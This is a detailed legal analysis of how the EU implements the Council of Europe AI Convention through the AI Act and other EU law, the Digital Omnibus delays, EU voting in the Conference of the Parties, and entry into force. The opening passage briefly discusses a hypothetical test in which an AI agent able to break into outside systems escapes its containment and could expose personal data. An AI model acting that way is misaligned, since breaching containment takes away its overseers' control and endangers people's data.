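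The Convention could not settle the dispute, because it was not in force and binds governments rather than companies. Its exception for risky tests also uses a different criterion, which is whether the test had the potential to interfere with human rights. An agent capable of breaking into outside systems could expose personal data, so a test might fall within the Convention even if the company had intended to keep the agent contained. The company's defenders could answer that the exception concerns how a test is conducted, and that a test with sound precautions is not covered merely because an unforeseeable fault defeated them. If the Convention did cover such a test and the AI Act did not, the EU would have to address the risk through other laws, such as those on data protection or cybercrime.

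## How the EU applies the Convention through the AI Act

The EU plans no new law to carry out the Convention. Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's decision to conclude the treaty allows implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The *acquis* is the whole body of EU law. The clause was already in the Commission's proposal of June 2025, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* shows.

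### The "exclusively" clause

The main effect of the clause is that the EU legislates to apply the Convention, instead of the 27 member states each passing their own law. This is because the AI Act's rules are "generally based on full harmonisation", which means that member states normally may not add stricter or looser rules in the fields those rules cover.

The clause is less strict than it sounds. The Council gives no closed list of the other relevant laws. Its examples are the laws that Cepeda and Cunha cited, such as the GDPR and the anti-discrimination directives, as well as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Much of this EU law also depends on national law. Directives take effect through national statutes, national authorities supervise most of the AI Act, and people usually enforce their EU rights in national courts.

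A benefit claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud model would therefore still appeal under national administrative law. If "exclusively" ruled out such law, the EU would lack many of the remedies that Article 14 of the Convention requires, since it has no general code of procedure for welfare offices. A sensible reading is that national law counts when it gives effect to EU law. Protections that a state created purely on its own initiative are harder to include under this reading.

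### Whether a person could rely on the Convention in court

Under Article 216(2) TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. The Court of Justice has held since 1974 that these agreements are part of EU law once they are in force. They rank below the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, but above regulations and directives, including the AI Act.

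Despite this rank, the Court lets people rely on a provision of an international agreement only if it is clear, precise and unconditional, meaning that it needs no further measure to take effect. Most of the Convention would fail this test because it leaves governments to choose the measures.

The closest precedent is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has also joined. In 2014 an Irish teacher who had become a mother through surrogacy relied on it to challenge an EU directive on equal treatment at work. The Court refused to test the directive against that convention, because its obligations depended on further action by the parties. If a claimant asked the Court to annul part of the AI Act, it would probably refuse to test the Act against the AI Convention too.

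The disability convention has nevertheless changed the outcome of cases, because courts must interpret EU legislation consistently with it as far as possible. In 2013 the Court relied on it in two Danish cases to hold that "disability" in the same directive can include a long-term illness that hinders a person at work. The AI Convention could have a similar effect. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions but does not specify how detailed these must be. A judge could use Article 14 of the Convention to assess whether an explanation is good enough for the person to contest the decision.

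The Council's decision on the AI Convention contains no provision to rule out direct reliance on the treaty, although the Council included one for the EU's trade agreement with South Korea. A government would have a weak argument that "exclusively" has the same effect, since the clause concerns implementation and mentions neither courts nor individual rights.

Interpretation of the AI Act could matter most where its market aims conflict with rights. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point to the Act's two legal bases, data protection and the internal market. They infer that privacy will be a priority, while authorities will have to weigh measures that protect other rights against the free movement of AI systems. The Charter outranks the Act, so they go too far when they suggest that the Act might in theory override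 Charter rights that people cannot invoke directly, such as freedom of expression. Their concern about weighing rights against free movement is better founded, and the Convention may ease it slightly. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, so a court that reads the Act alongside the Convention has a reason to give rights more weight.

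### Treaty duties and the matching EU rules

The last column of the table below shows when each set of rules began or will begin to apply, after the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| EU rules | What they require | Treaty duties they help to meet | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: prohibitions | No social scoring, harmful manipulation and certain other practices | Dignity and autonomy (Article 7); considering bans (16) | February 2025; two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
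| AI Act, Articles 8 to 26: high-risk duties | Risk management, sound data, records, accuracy, human oversight | Oversight (8), equality (10), reliability (12), documentation (14), risk management (16) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on people's rights before first use | Risk assessment (16) | 2 December 2027 |
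| AI Act, Article 50: transparency | Notice of contact with an AI system; marking of AI-generated content; disclosure of deepfakes | Transparency (8), notice (15) | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 85 and 86: complaints and explanations | Complaints to a supervisory authority; explanations of decisions based on listed high-risk systems | Remedies (14) | 2 August 2026, but explanations depend on the postponed high-risk rules |
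| GDPR | Lawful use of personal data, impact assessments, access to data, limits on fully automated decisions | Privacy (11); parts of 14 to 16 | 2018 |
| Directives against discrimination | Equal treatment at work on several grounds; wider protection against racial and sex discrimination | Equality (10), non-discrimination (17) | Mostly since 2003 |
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks to rights, public debate and elections | Democratic processes (5), risk management (16) | Fully since February 2024 |
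| Product liability law | Compensation for injury, damaged property and some other losses | Accountability (9) | Older rules since the 1980s; new directive from 9 December 2026 |

Product liability law contributes less to applying the Convention than these lists suggest. The Council's decision cites the 1985 directive, which a new one replaces for products sold from 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly covers software, but it provides compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination or a wrongly refused benefit. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People whose rights an AI system has violated will therefore mostly have to seek compensation under data protection law, equality law or national law.

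The impact assessment, which Cepeda and Cunha call an important "bridge" between the Act and the treaty, is also less settled than that description implies. Lewis and colleagues point out that existing methods examine one right or a group of related rights, such as privacy or disability rights. The Act appears to require a review of every right that a system could affect, and in 2025 nobody had defined what form or content would be acceptable. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, and assessors may reuse parts of a data protection assessment. Reuse saves work but could draw their attention back to privacy.

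### Human oversight

Human oversight is the strongest example supporting the committees' claim that EU law goes further than the treaty. It means that a person reviews, confirms or overrules a system's output in an individual case. Amoroso (2025), in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes this from the "oversight" that Article 8 of the Convention requires, which can consist of audits, review boards or supervisory authorities.

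In December 2021, the Council of Europe's preparatory committee proposed, as a minimum for the public sector, a compulsory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The negotiators dropped that right in 2023. In their December 2023 draft, they kept a passage recognising the importance of human review, in square brackets to show that it was not yet agreed, but they later deleted it too. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly both called for human review to be restored, without success. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States opposed any binding wording on the subject, but no official record confirms them.

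According to the explanatory report, safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight". In treaty law, an explanatory report that government experts wrote and other parties accepted can form part of a treaty's context, which would give it considerable weight, but the drafters of this report disclaimed that authority. Amoroso therefore treats it as an aid for interpreting unclear passages and reads "should" as a strong preference that falls short of an obligation.

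Amoroso finds a better basis for a duty in human rights law, which requires states to protect people actively. Amoroso argues that AI systems make errors that people would often notice, because the systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what they mean. Whether current systems understand anything is disputed, but the argument does not depend on the answer, because a human check is useful as long as people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

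The AI Act expressly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for excessive trust in its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cepeda and Cunha are right that EU law goes further than the Convention on this point.

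The Act does not give individuals the right to human review that the preparatory committee wanted. The GDPR does, but generally only for decisions based solely on automated processing. If an official makes a decision with the help of an AI system that is not high-risk, neither law guarantees review by a second person.

### A licensing tool outside the high-risk list

The committees' claim is hardest to defend for systems that affect rights but are not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. According to one of its recitals, bias in these tools can restrict rights or keep certain groups from public services.

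A city might score applicants for street trading licences by how likely they are to break the rules, and show the score to an official before the official decides. The Act's high-risk list covers access to essential public benefits and services, but these licences probably do not count as either. If they do not, the high-risk duties, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation under Article 86 would not apply.

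Other EU law would still meet several of the treaty's duties:

- **Privacy:** the GDPR applies in full to the applicants' personal data.
- **Equality:** a trading licence gives access to self-employment, so the EU directives prohibit discrimination on grounds of race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For a permit unrelated to work, they would cover fewer grounds.
- **Risk assessment:** the city would probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, because it systematically evaluates people and uses the results in decisions with legal effects. That assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, not only to their privacy.
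- **Complaints:** an applicant could complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

Bias testing would remain largely voluntary. An article in the Omnibus allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, but it does not require them to do so.

Whether a rejected applicant learns enough to contest the decision depends on how the official uses the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If the city's officials routinely follow the score, the applicant can ask how the model works and demand that a person reconsider. If they also weigh other evidence, the applicant may not have those rights. The Convention's duty to provide information is wider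 in this respect because it covers decisions that a system "substantially informed", though only if the system could significantly affect human rights. National rules on giving reasons would usually fill the gap, but the word "exclusively" makes it awkward for the EU to count them towards applying the Convention.

In this example, EU law meets most of the treaty's duties because the tool uses personal data. A model that ranks neighbourhoods for bus service cuts might use no personal data, but its effects could fall mainly on one ethnic group. EU equality law might help the residents, but the GDPR would not require anyone to assess the model's risks or explain its results.

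Providers of listed systems can also avoid the duties if they judge that one of the Act's exceptions applies, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. Lewis and colleagues ask who will check these self-assessments. Providers must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the assessment. But the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register entry, which will make it harder for journalists and rights groups to spot doubtful cases.

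### Harms to democracy

EU law is much more specific about elections and public debate than the Convention, which only requires governments to try to protect them. The AI Act classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, and its transparency rules cover deepfakes. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections. Another regulation requires labels on political advertisements and restricts how advertisers target them.

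EU law covers political institutions less thoroughly. The Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests that governments consider, among other things, the risks AI poses to checks on the executive, the division of power between levels of government and the rights of political minorities. The AI Act covers certain systems that help judges interpret facts and law, but its other safeguards mostly concern harm to people. The Act's impact assessment covers only fundamental rights, although Cepeda and Cunha wrote in their explanatory statement to the European Parliament's recommendation that it "directly reflects" the treaty's concern with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

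A government could use AI to draft regulations faster than parliament can properly examine them. Nobody could point to a decision against them personally, and the practice does not match any use on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Council of Europe's voluntary HUDERIA method would prompt officials to consider the effect on democratic institutions, but no EU law clearly requires them to. The EU may not have the power to regulate the balance between a member state's government and its parliament. The Convention's mild wording makes a breach unlikely, but EU law goes no further than the treaty on this subject.

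### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June. The two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

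The law requires stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and welfare decisions, to meet the duties from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. High-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. They argued that keeping the original dates would have raised costs unjustifiably.

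The groups that had provided the majority for the Convention also did so for the Omnibus, except for The Left. Its members had supported the Convention almost unanimously, but 31 of the 41 who took part voted against the Omnibus. Most of the Patriots and ECR abstained, as did all 22 voting members of ESN. Among French members, 57 of 73 abstained and seven voted in favour.

Some of the changes strengthen protection. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as those that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. Users violate the ban only if they use a system in order to create such material. These rules support the treaty's principle of human dignity and give children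 some of the concrete protection that Cepeda and Cunha hoped for.

Other changes loosen existing duties. Companies and public bodies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act. That authority must respond without undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, but the extra step could still slow investigations.

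*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. The paper objects that the Act still demands too much for high-risk systems. For the Convention, however, the limited changes are reassuring because the duties meant to implement it remain largely intact. It is still unclear what applies until those duties take effect.

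### If the Convention enters into force before the high-risk duties

The Convention could enter into force before December 2027. The EU would then be bound by the treaty before the central part of its main implementing law applied. Cunha replies that data protection and other EU law continue to apply in the meantime.

The explanatory report supports him, since it lists data protection and non-discrimination law among the existing laws that parties may rely on. Much of the AI Act also applies already, including its prohibitions, transparency rules and rules on general-purpose models.

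The reply is less convincing in the benefit claimant's case. In mid-2027 the claimant could use the GDPR to request their data, complain about unlawful processing and, if the refusal was in effect automated, demand human review. The agency would probably have to assess the data protection risks. But the AI Act would not yet require tests of the model's accuracy, automatic records of its operation or a trained overseer with the authority to reject its scores. The GDPR requires accuracy and accountability only in general terms, so the treaty's duties on reliability and documentation would have the weakest support.

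The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not postponed, but it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, so until then the right probably applies to no system.

For systems already in use, the gap could last much longer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. But the high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that reaches the market or enters service before the new dates, unless its design later changes significantly. If the welfare agency introduces its fraud model in November 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus kept the original Act's 2030 deadline for public authorities but postponed the starting date, so more systems benefit from the later deadline.

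A bank with an equally old credit model has no final deadline. The exemption also allows a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model to keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore release a credit model just before the deadline and supply it to new banks for years.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems fits poorly with the Convention, which has no comparable exemption and makes its strictest demands on public authorities. The exemption also weakens the EU's declaration on private companies, because the declaration relies on the AI Act. However, the declaration also refers to other EU law, so Cunha's argument could still hold.

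The delay would probably not put the EU in clear breach. The Convention lets parties choose their measures and adapt them to the risk, and the EU could point to the GDPR, the parts of the AI Act that already apply, and a fixed timetable for the rest. The EU's position would be harder to defend if evidence accumulated that a public system with serious effects, such as the fraud model, was making errors and the authorities did nothing before 2030.

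The delay undermines the committees' claim that EU law "already" sets a higher level of protection. The high-risk duties did not apply when LIBE and IMCO adopted the recommendation in January 2026, and the Commission had proposed two months earlier to postpone them. Both committees voted to postpone the duties seven weeks after recommending consent.

A person harmed before the duties apply could hardly use the Convention to bring them forward. Its terms are probably too general for the Court of Justice to rely on them to annul the new dates, and a court cannot interpret a fixed date, 2 December 2027, as an earlier one.

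## Why the EU joined without its member states, and how compliance is checked

The EU ratified the Convention alone. None of its 27 member states has signed it, and under EU law none may ratify it without the EU's permission. The Council of the EU justified this by citing exclusive competence, the rule that in some fields only the EU may conclude treaties. Portugal and Italy doubted that the rule applied. Both countries, along with France, insisted that the EU should have 27 votes in the treaty's Conference of the Parties.

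### The argument for exclusive competence

Many EU treaties are "mixed", meaning the EU and its member states join them together. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, however, only the EU can conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". This rule is meant to stop member states from making promises to other countries that interfere with EU law.

In recital 5 of its decision, the Council of the European Union found that the Convention and the AI Act largely coincide in whom and what they cover and in what they require. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, complement the Act. The Council concluded that the Convention may affect these common rules, and that the EU therefore has exclusive competence and "only the Union should become a party".

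The Court of Justice developed this test in 1971, in a case about the working hours of lorry crews. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) cites four later rulings:

- **Broadcasters' rights (C-114/12, 2014):** The Council and the member states had decided to negotiate jointly on a planned Council of Europe convention. The Court annulled the decision because EU law already covered most of the field.
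- **Child abduction (Opinion 1/13, 2014):** Only the EU could accept new countries into the Hague Convention on international child abduction, because the accessions could affect an EU regulation on family law.
- **Green electricity (C-66/13, 2014):** The Court ruled out a separate agreement between Italy and Switzerland on guarantees that electricity came from renewable sources.
- **Books for blind people (Opinion 3/15, 2017):** The EU could conclude the Marrakesh Treaty alone, although EU copyright law left member states some freedom over exceptions for disabled people. They had to use that freedom within limits set by EU law.

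Under these rulings, a treaty and EU law need not overlap completely, as long as EU rules already cover the field to a large extent. The AI Convention probably meets this test, despite the gaps in EU law on harm to democratic institutions and on systems outside the high-risk list.

The best legal argument against exclusive competence comes from a 1993 ruling on a labour treaty about chemicals. The Court found that minimum standards in a treaty do not affect EU rules that are also minimum standards, because a member state can comply with both by applying the stricter one. The AI Convention also sets minimum standards. The argument works for the EU's equality directives, which allow member states to protect people further, but it is weak for the AI Act, which mostly rules out stricter national requirements. The case for exclusive competence therefore depends mainly on the Act.

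### Objections from Portugal, Italy and France

The governments first voted on this question when they authorised the EU's signature in August 2024. Twenty-four voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. Portugal and France attached statements.

Portugal argued that the treaty concerned shared competences, particularly in matters that the AI Act leaves out, and gave national security as its main example. It pointed out that the Convention does not fully exempt national security, because the exemption assumes that governments respect international law. Portugal concluded that the treaty touched a subject outside the EU's powers.

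Italy made a similar argument in July 2025, in a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), citing national security and adding that the AI Act needs national legislation to take full effect. The Marrakesh ruling weakens the point about legislation, since national legislation that carries out an EU law stays within limits set by the EU. Portugal's point is harder to answer, because the Council's instruction to the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference does not settle whether the EU had the power to accept the treaty's wording on the subject.

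In its statement, France said it wanted a guarantee that the EU would have 27 votes or, failing that, that the member states could join as well. If neither happened, France would consider "all appropriate steps". It did not dispute the EU's competence.

None of these governments tried to stop the EU from joining. According to a note from the Council of the European Union, a Council working party examined the Commission's proposal in June and July 2025, and no delegation asked for changes to the text. All 27 governments, including Italy's, then voted to request Parliament's consent. The member states' deputy ambassadors cleared the decision on 15 April 2026, and on 21 April it was on the list of items ministers adopt without debate (Council of the European Union (2026)).

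### Why the member states do not need to ratify

Under the procedure the EU chose, its ratification of the treaty needed no approval from the 27 national parliaments, and a member state that ratified on its own would breach EU law. Some accounts wrongly give the impression that the member states have to ratify it too. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, a news item from a project on digital governance, describes the EU as a party "alongside individual member states". Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief published in December, recommended swift ratification "by both the EU and its member states".

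The mistake is understandable because the treaty itself allows EU member states to join. Article 30 opens it to every member of the Council of Europe, and Article 27(2) requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. Because no member state is a party, that clause currently has little effect. It could still matter to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply much of the EU's internal market law.

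Once the Convention is in force, EU law will oblige the member states to respect it, but only the EU will be responsible to the other parties for compliance. If Japan became a party and objected to a Spanish welfare agency's fraud model, it would have to raise the objection with the EU. The EU has declared that the Convention applies to the member states' territory "with regard to the competence of the Union". On matters that only a member state may regulate, other parties may be unable to hold anyone on the European side to the Convention.

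### What the Conference of the Parties can do

The Conference consists of representatives of the parties. States that have only signed are not members. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe calls it together when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The treaty does not fix how often it meets. Article 23, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, gives it these tasks:

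- helping parties to apply the treaty, and identifying problems, including the effects of their declarations;
- considering additions and amendments;
- making recommendations on interpretation and application;
- exchanging information on legal, policy and technological developments;
- helping to settle disputes amicably;
- cooperating with outside groups, through public hearings where appropriate.

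The power to interpret could prove the most important, because the treaty leaves many terms open. The Conference could recommend, for example, how to judge whether an AI system has "substantially informed" the refusal of a benefit, or whether a company has "made available" a model that it uses only internally. Its recommendations would not be binding, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes them as a joint opinion that parties should take into account in good faith. A national court could also find a recommendation persuasive, especially if every party had agreed to it.

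The Conference, any party or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment to the treaty. The Committee must approve the text and every party must then accept it, so a single party can block the change. An amendment takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance. The drafters intended this procedure for minor technical changes and expected larger ones to be made through separate protocols.

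The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. The Council of Europe defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote. The treaty has no provision for a missed deadline. It also leaves the rules to set how many votes each party has and what majority a decision needs.

### The EU's aim of 27 votes

The Council wants the Conference to give the EU 27 votes, one for each member state. The table shows the EU's share if every other party has one vote.

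| Other parties | EU share with 27 votes | EU share with one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the minimum for entry into force | 27 of 31 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 20, about as many as have signed | 27 of 47 (57%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| 30, every state outside the EU that may sign | 27 of 57 (47%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

If the EU had 27 votes, it could win any simple majority vote alone until there were at least 27 other parties. Even if there were 30 others, it could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. If it had one vote, it would have the same voting power as San Marino, another signatory.

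The main argument for giving the EU 27 votes is that the treaty will apply in 27 countries. The member states would have had one vote each if they had joined separately, so the EU is not asking for more influence than they could have had.

Other parties have good reasons to object. According to the Council of Europe, the Conference is meant to ensure "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions, which is hard to reconcile with letting one party outvote all the others. The EU's member states would also vote as a bloc, whereas 27 separate parties might disagree with one another. Governments outside Europe may hesitate to join if the EU can decide on its own what the Conference recommends about their laws.

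Other Council of Europe treaties only partly support the EU's request. Under the 1979 Bern Convention on wildlife, the EU has one vote for each member state that is a party, and it may not vote when those states vote. The 2018 protocol that modernises the Council of Europe's data protection treaty uses the same formula. Applied literally to the AI Convention, the formula would give the EU no votes, because none of its member states is a party. The EU therefore needs the other parties to extend the formula to member states that have not joined.

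The data protection protocol also contains a possible compromise. When its committee reviews whether a party complies, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, including a majority of the states outside the EU. A similar rule in the AI Conference could give the EU its 27 votes without letting it decide alone whether other countries comply.

### The fallback: letting the member states join

If the EU cannot obtain 27 votes, the Commission "should propose" that the Council allow the member states to join alongside the EU. Article 2(1) TFEU permits this by letting the EU empower member states to act in a field of its exclusive competence. The Council has authorised member states to ratify other Council of Europe treaties in the EU's interest, including the data protection protocol in 2019 and a protocol on electronic evidence in 2023. Only states could join those protocols at the time, whereas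 the EU has already joined the AI Convention.

In its August 2024 statement, the European Commission promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action" and defended its right to decide what to propose. By June 2025, it had written in its proposal that it "will propose" the fallback. This commitment is in a recital rather than an operative article, so a government would find it difficult to enforce.

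The fallback strengthens the EU's bargaining position. If a country refused to give the EU 27 votes, the 27 member states might join with one vote each, and under the Bern formula the EU could then cast those votes for them. But the member states would need time to ratify, and some might need their parliaments' approval, so it is very unlikely that all of them could finish within the twelve months the Conference has to adopt its rules. In the meantime the EU could withhold its agreement to the rules, though this would delay the whole system of supervision.

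### How the EU would decide its position

The Commission would cast all 27 votes together, after "enhanced coordination" with the member states. It would invite each member state to send one representative as part of the EU delegation. When the Conference is about to adopt acts with legal effects, such as its rules of procedure, the Council sets the EU's position under Article 218(9) TFEU on a proposal from the Commission. The Council also wants a say in every other position, "whatever its nature".

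A dispute in November 2025 showed how difficult this coordination could be. The Council of the European Union was preparing an EU position on a draft Council of Europe recommendation about equality and AI. Hungary opposed it and Bulgaria abstained, according to statements attached to the Council's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). Bulgaria objected to gender-related terms that it considered incompatible with its constitution. Hungary argued that a non-binding recommendation had no legal effects, so no decision under Article 218(9) was needed.

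The Conference's recommendations will not be binding either, so Hungary could raise its objection again each time the Conference interprets the treaty. Hungary also argued that a partial overlap with the AI Act did not justify using Article 114, which is also the legal basis for joining the Convention. The Council can normally settle such disagreements by qualified majority. The Commission would then cast all 27 votes for the majority's position, even if some governments had opposed it.

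The ban on discussing national security could also reduce the EU's influence. Other parties could ask the Conference to recommend limits on what governments may exempt as national security, and the Council has not explained whether the Commission should then abstain or leave the room. If it did either, the remaining parties would decide, without the EU's 27 votes, on an interpretation that could influence how courts in Europe read the treaty.

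### Reports and oversight bodies

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that, though the treaty sets no interval for later reports. The report covers what the party has done about AI used by public authorities and by companies. The Conference will choose its format and the procedure for examining it. The treaty does not require anyone to publish the reports. The drafters encouraged parties to invite countries that have signed the treaty but not become parties to share information as well.

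The EU will submit one report for all 27 member states. If the Convention entered into force in 2027, the report would be due in 2029. The EU could then report that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were in force, although a welfare agency's old fraud model might not have to meet them until August 2030.

One or more oversight bodies supervise compliance within each party. Article 26 requires them to be independent and impartial, and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A party may use existing bodies, such as data protection authorities, or create new ones. The Council of Europe interprets independence as "a sufficient degree of distance" from the executive and the legislature. It accepts oversight units inside government departments, so a country could comply without setting up a separate regulator.

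The EU has not named a single oversight body for the Convention. The European Commission wrote that it would ensure monitoring and implementation at EU level "in accordance with the Treaties". But the Commission is the EU's executive, which makes it poorly suited to be an independent supervisor, especially of its own use of AI. Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor already oversees the Commission's use of AI, while national authorities supervise most other systems. Together these bodies could meet the Convention's oversight requirement if the member states give them enough staff and powers.

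### Disputes and penalties

The Convention has no court, and the Conference cannot impose fines. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. If both sides agree, they may go to arbitration or turn to the Conference, which can only advise them. The International Court of Justice could not hear a dispute involving the EU, because only states can be parties to its cases.

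Nor can individuals, such as the wrongly refused benefit claimant, complain to the Conference.

The Conference can restrict a party's participation only if the Council of Europe has expelled it for a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, though similar measures are possible against a non-member if the Committee of Ministers has ended relations with it on comparable grounds. Neither rule covers a party that simply fails to apply the AI Convention.

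Inside the EU, enforcement could be stronger than the treaty requires. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaching an agreement the EU has concluded. In 2004 the Court found that France had broken a Mediterranean pollution treaty by allowing a power station to discharge fresh water and silt into a lagoon. If a state disobeys such a judgment, the Court can fine it. The Commission would probably prefer to rely on the AI Act, however, because the AI Convention's wording is so general that a breach would be harder to prove in court.

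### Whether the Conference can make up for the missing compliance mechanism

Hoxtell criticises the Convention for lacking a clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as independent monitoring or review of governments' conduct. National oversight bodies do not fill this gap, because they supervise AI within a country and may have no power to judge whether the government has carried out the treaty. Hoxtell warns that without credible checks, governments' practice is likely to drift from their commitments.

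The brief proposes that the EU press for several features when the parties design the Conference:

- a process for reviewing how each party applies the treaty;
- publication of the parties' reports and of the Conference's assessments;
- regular channels through which civil society can contribute;
- over time, power for the Conference to adopt further protocols or guidance on interpretation.

Publishing reports would take the least work of these proposals and would let outsiders check a government's claims. For instance, if a government reported that people can contest automated welfare decisions, a claimants' group could send the Conference refusal letters that gave no reasons. A review process would add more, because somebody would have to respond to that evidence. The proposal for new protocols goes furthest, since the present treaty gives the Conference no power to adopt them by itself.

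Hoxtell also acknowledges that strict reporting and review might improve compliance but discourage other countries from joining. The brief argues that the EU will have the most influence over how strict the rules are if it ratifies early, because the first parties will write them. The EU has since ratified the convention.

Defenders of the treaty can answer that its silence leaves the Conference free to build a mechanism. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) expected reporting, peer pressure and "a dynamic interpretation" by the Conference to bring progress over time. The explanatory report also says that the rules of procedure must ensure effective follow-up.

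The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime supports this answer. Its text provides for little more than periodic consultation between the parties, in wording much like the AI Convention's. But the parties' committee has assessed how they apply particular articles and issued guidance notes on what the treaty means.

But the cybercrime parties had a strong interest in one another's compliance, since police in one country need evidence held in another. Governments have less to gain from checking how a foreign welfare agency uses AI. Because the rules must be agreed by consensus, a single party could also block independent review. The EU will need that party to agree to its 27 votes in the same negotiation, and may have to give up some scrutiny in return.

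## Ratification and the conditions for entry into force

The EU was the first signatory to ratify the Convention, and for more than five months it was the only one. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from its Treaty Office. The November list, as it stood on the 26th, shows no further ratification, and the treaty still needed three more to enter into force.

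### The EU's last two steps

On 21 April 2026, foreign ministers meeting in Luxembourg adopted the decision to conclude the Convention. It was item 32 on the Council of the European Union's *List of 'A' Items* (2026), which ministers approve as a block. Although the item was listed under telecommunications, foreign ministers could adopt it because the Council is legally a single institution, whichever ministers attend. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, signed the decision because she chairs the foreign ministers' meetings. The Council's *Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2026), issued the next day, confirms the adoption.

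The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May by depositing its instrument at the Committee of Ministers' session in Chișinău, two days after the Official Journal published the decision and the treaty. It could have ratified in April, because the decision took effect at once, but governments often save such acts for a ministerial meeting. The Council of Europe's list for May records signatures or ratifications of ten treaties on that day. The EU also ratified a convention that sets up an international claims commission for Ukraine. Moldova, the host, ratified the protocol that modernises the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, but not the AI Convention.

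Until the Convention enters into force, the EU does not have to report to anyone or carry out the treaty's duties on remedies and risk management.

### How the threshold works

Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. A three-month period begins with the ratification that meets both conditions, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends.

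If the last ratification needed arrives on 15 January 2027, the three-month period ends on 15 April and the Convention enters into force on 1 May. Any other day in January would give the same result. Even if three more signatories ratified in December 2026, the Convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

If the last ratification needed came in August 2027, the Convention would enter into force on 1 December 2027, one day before the AI Act's postponed duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin. If it came later, those duties would already apply to new stand-alone systems when the Convention took effect, though older systems would keep their exemption.

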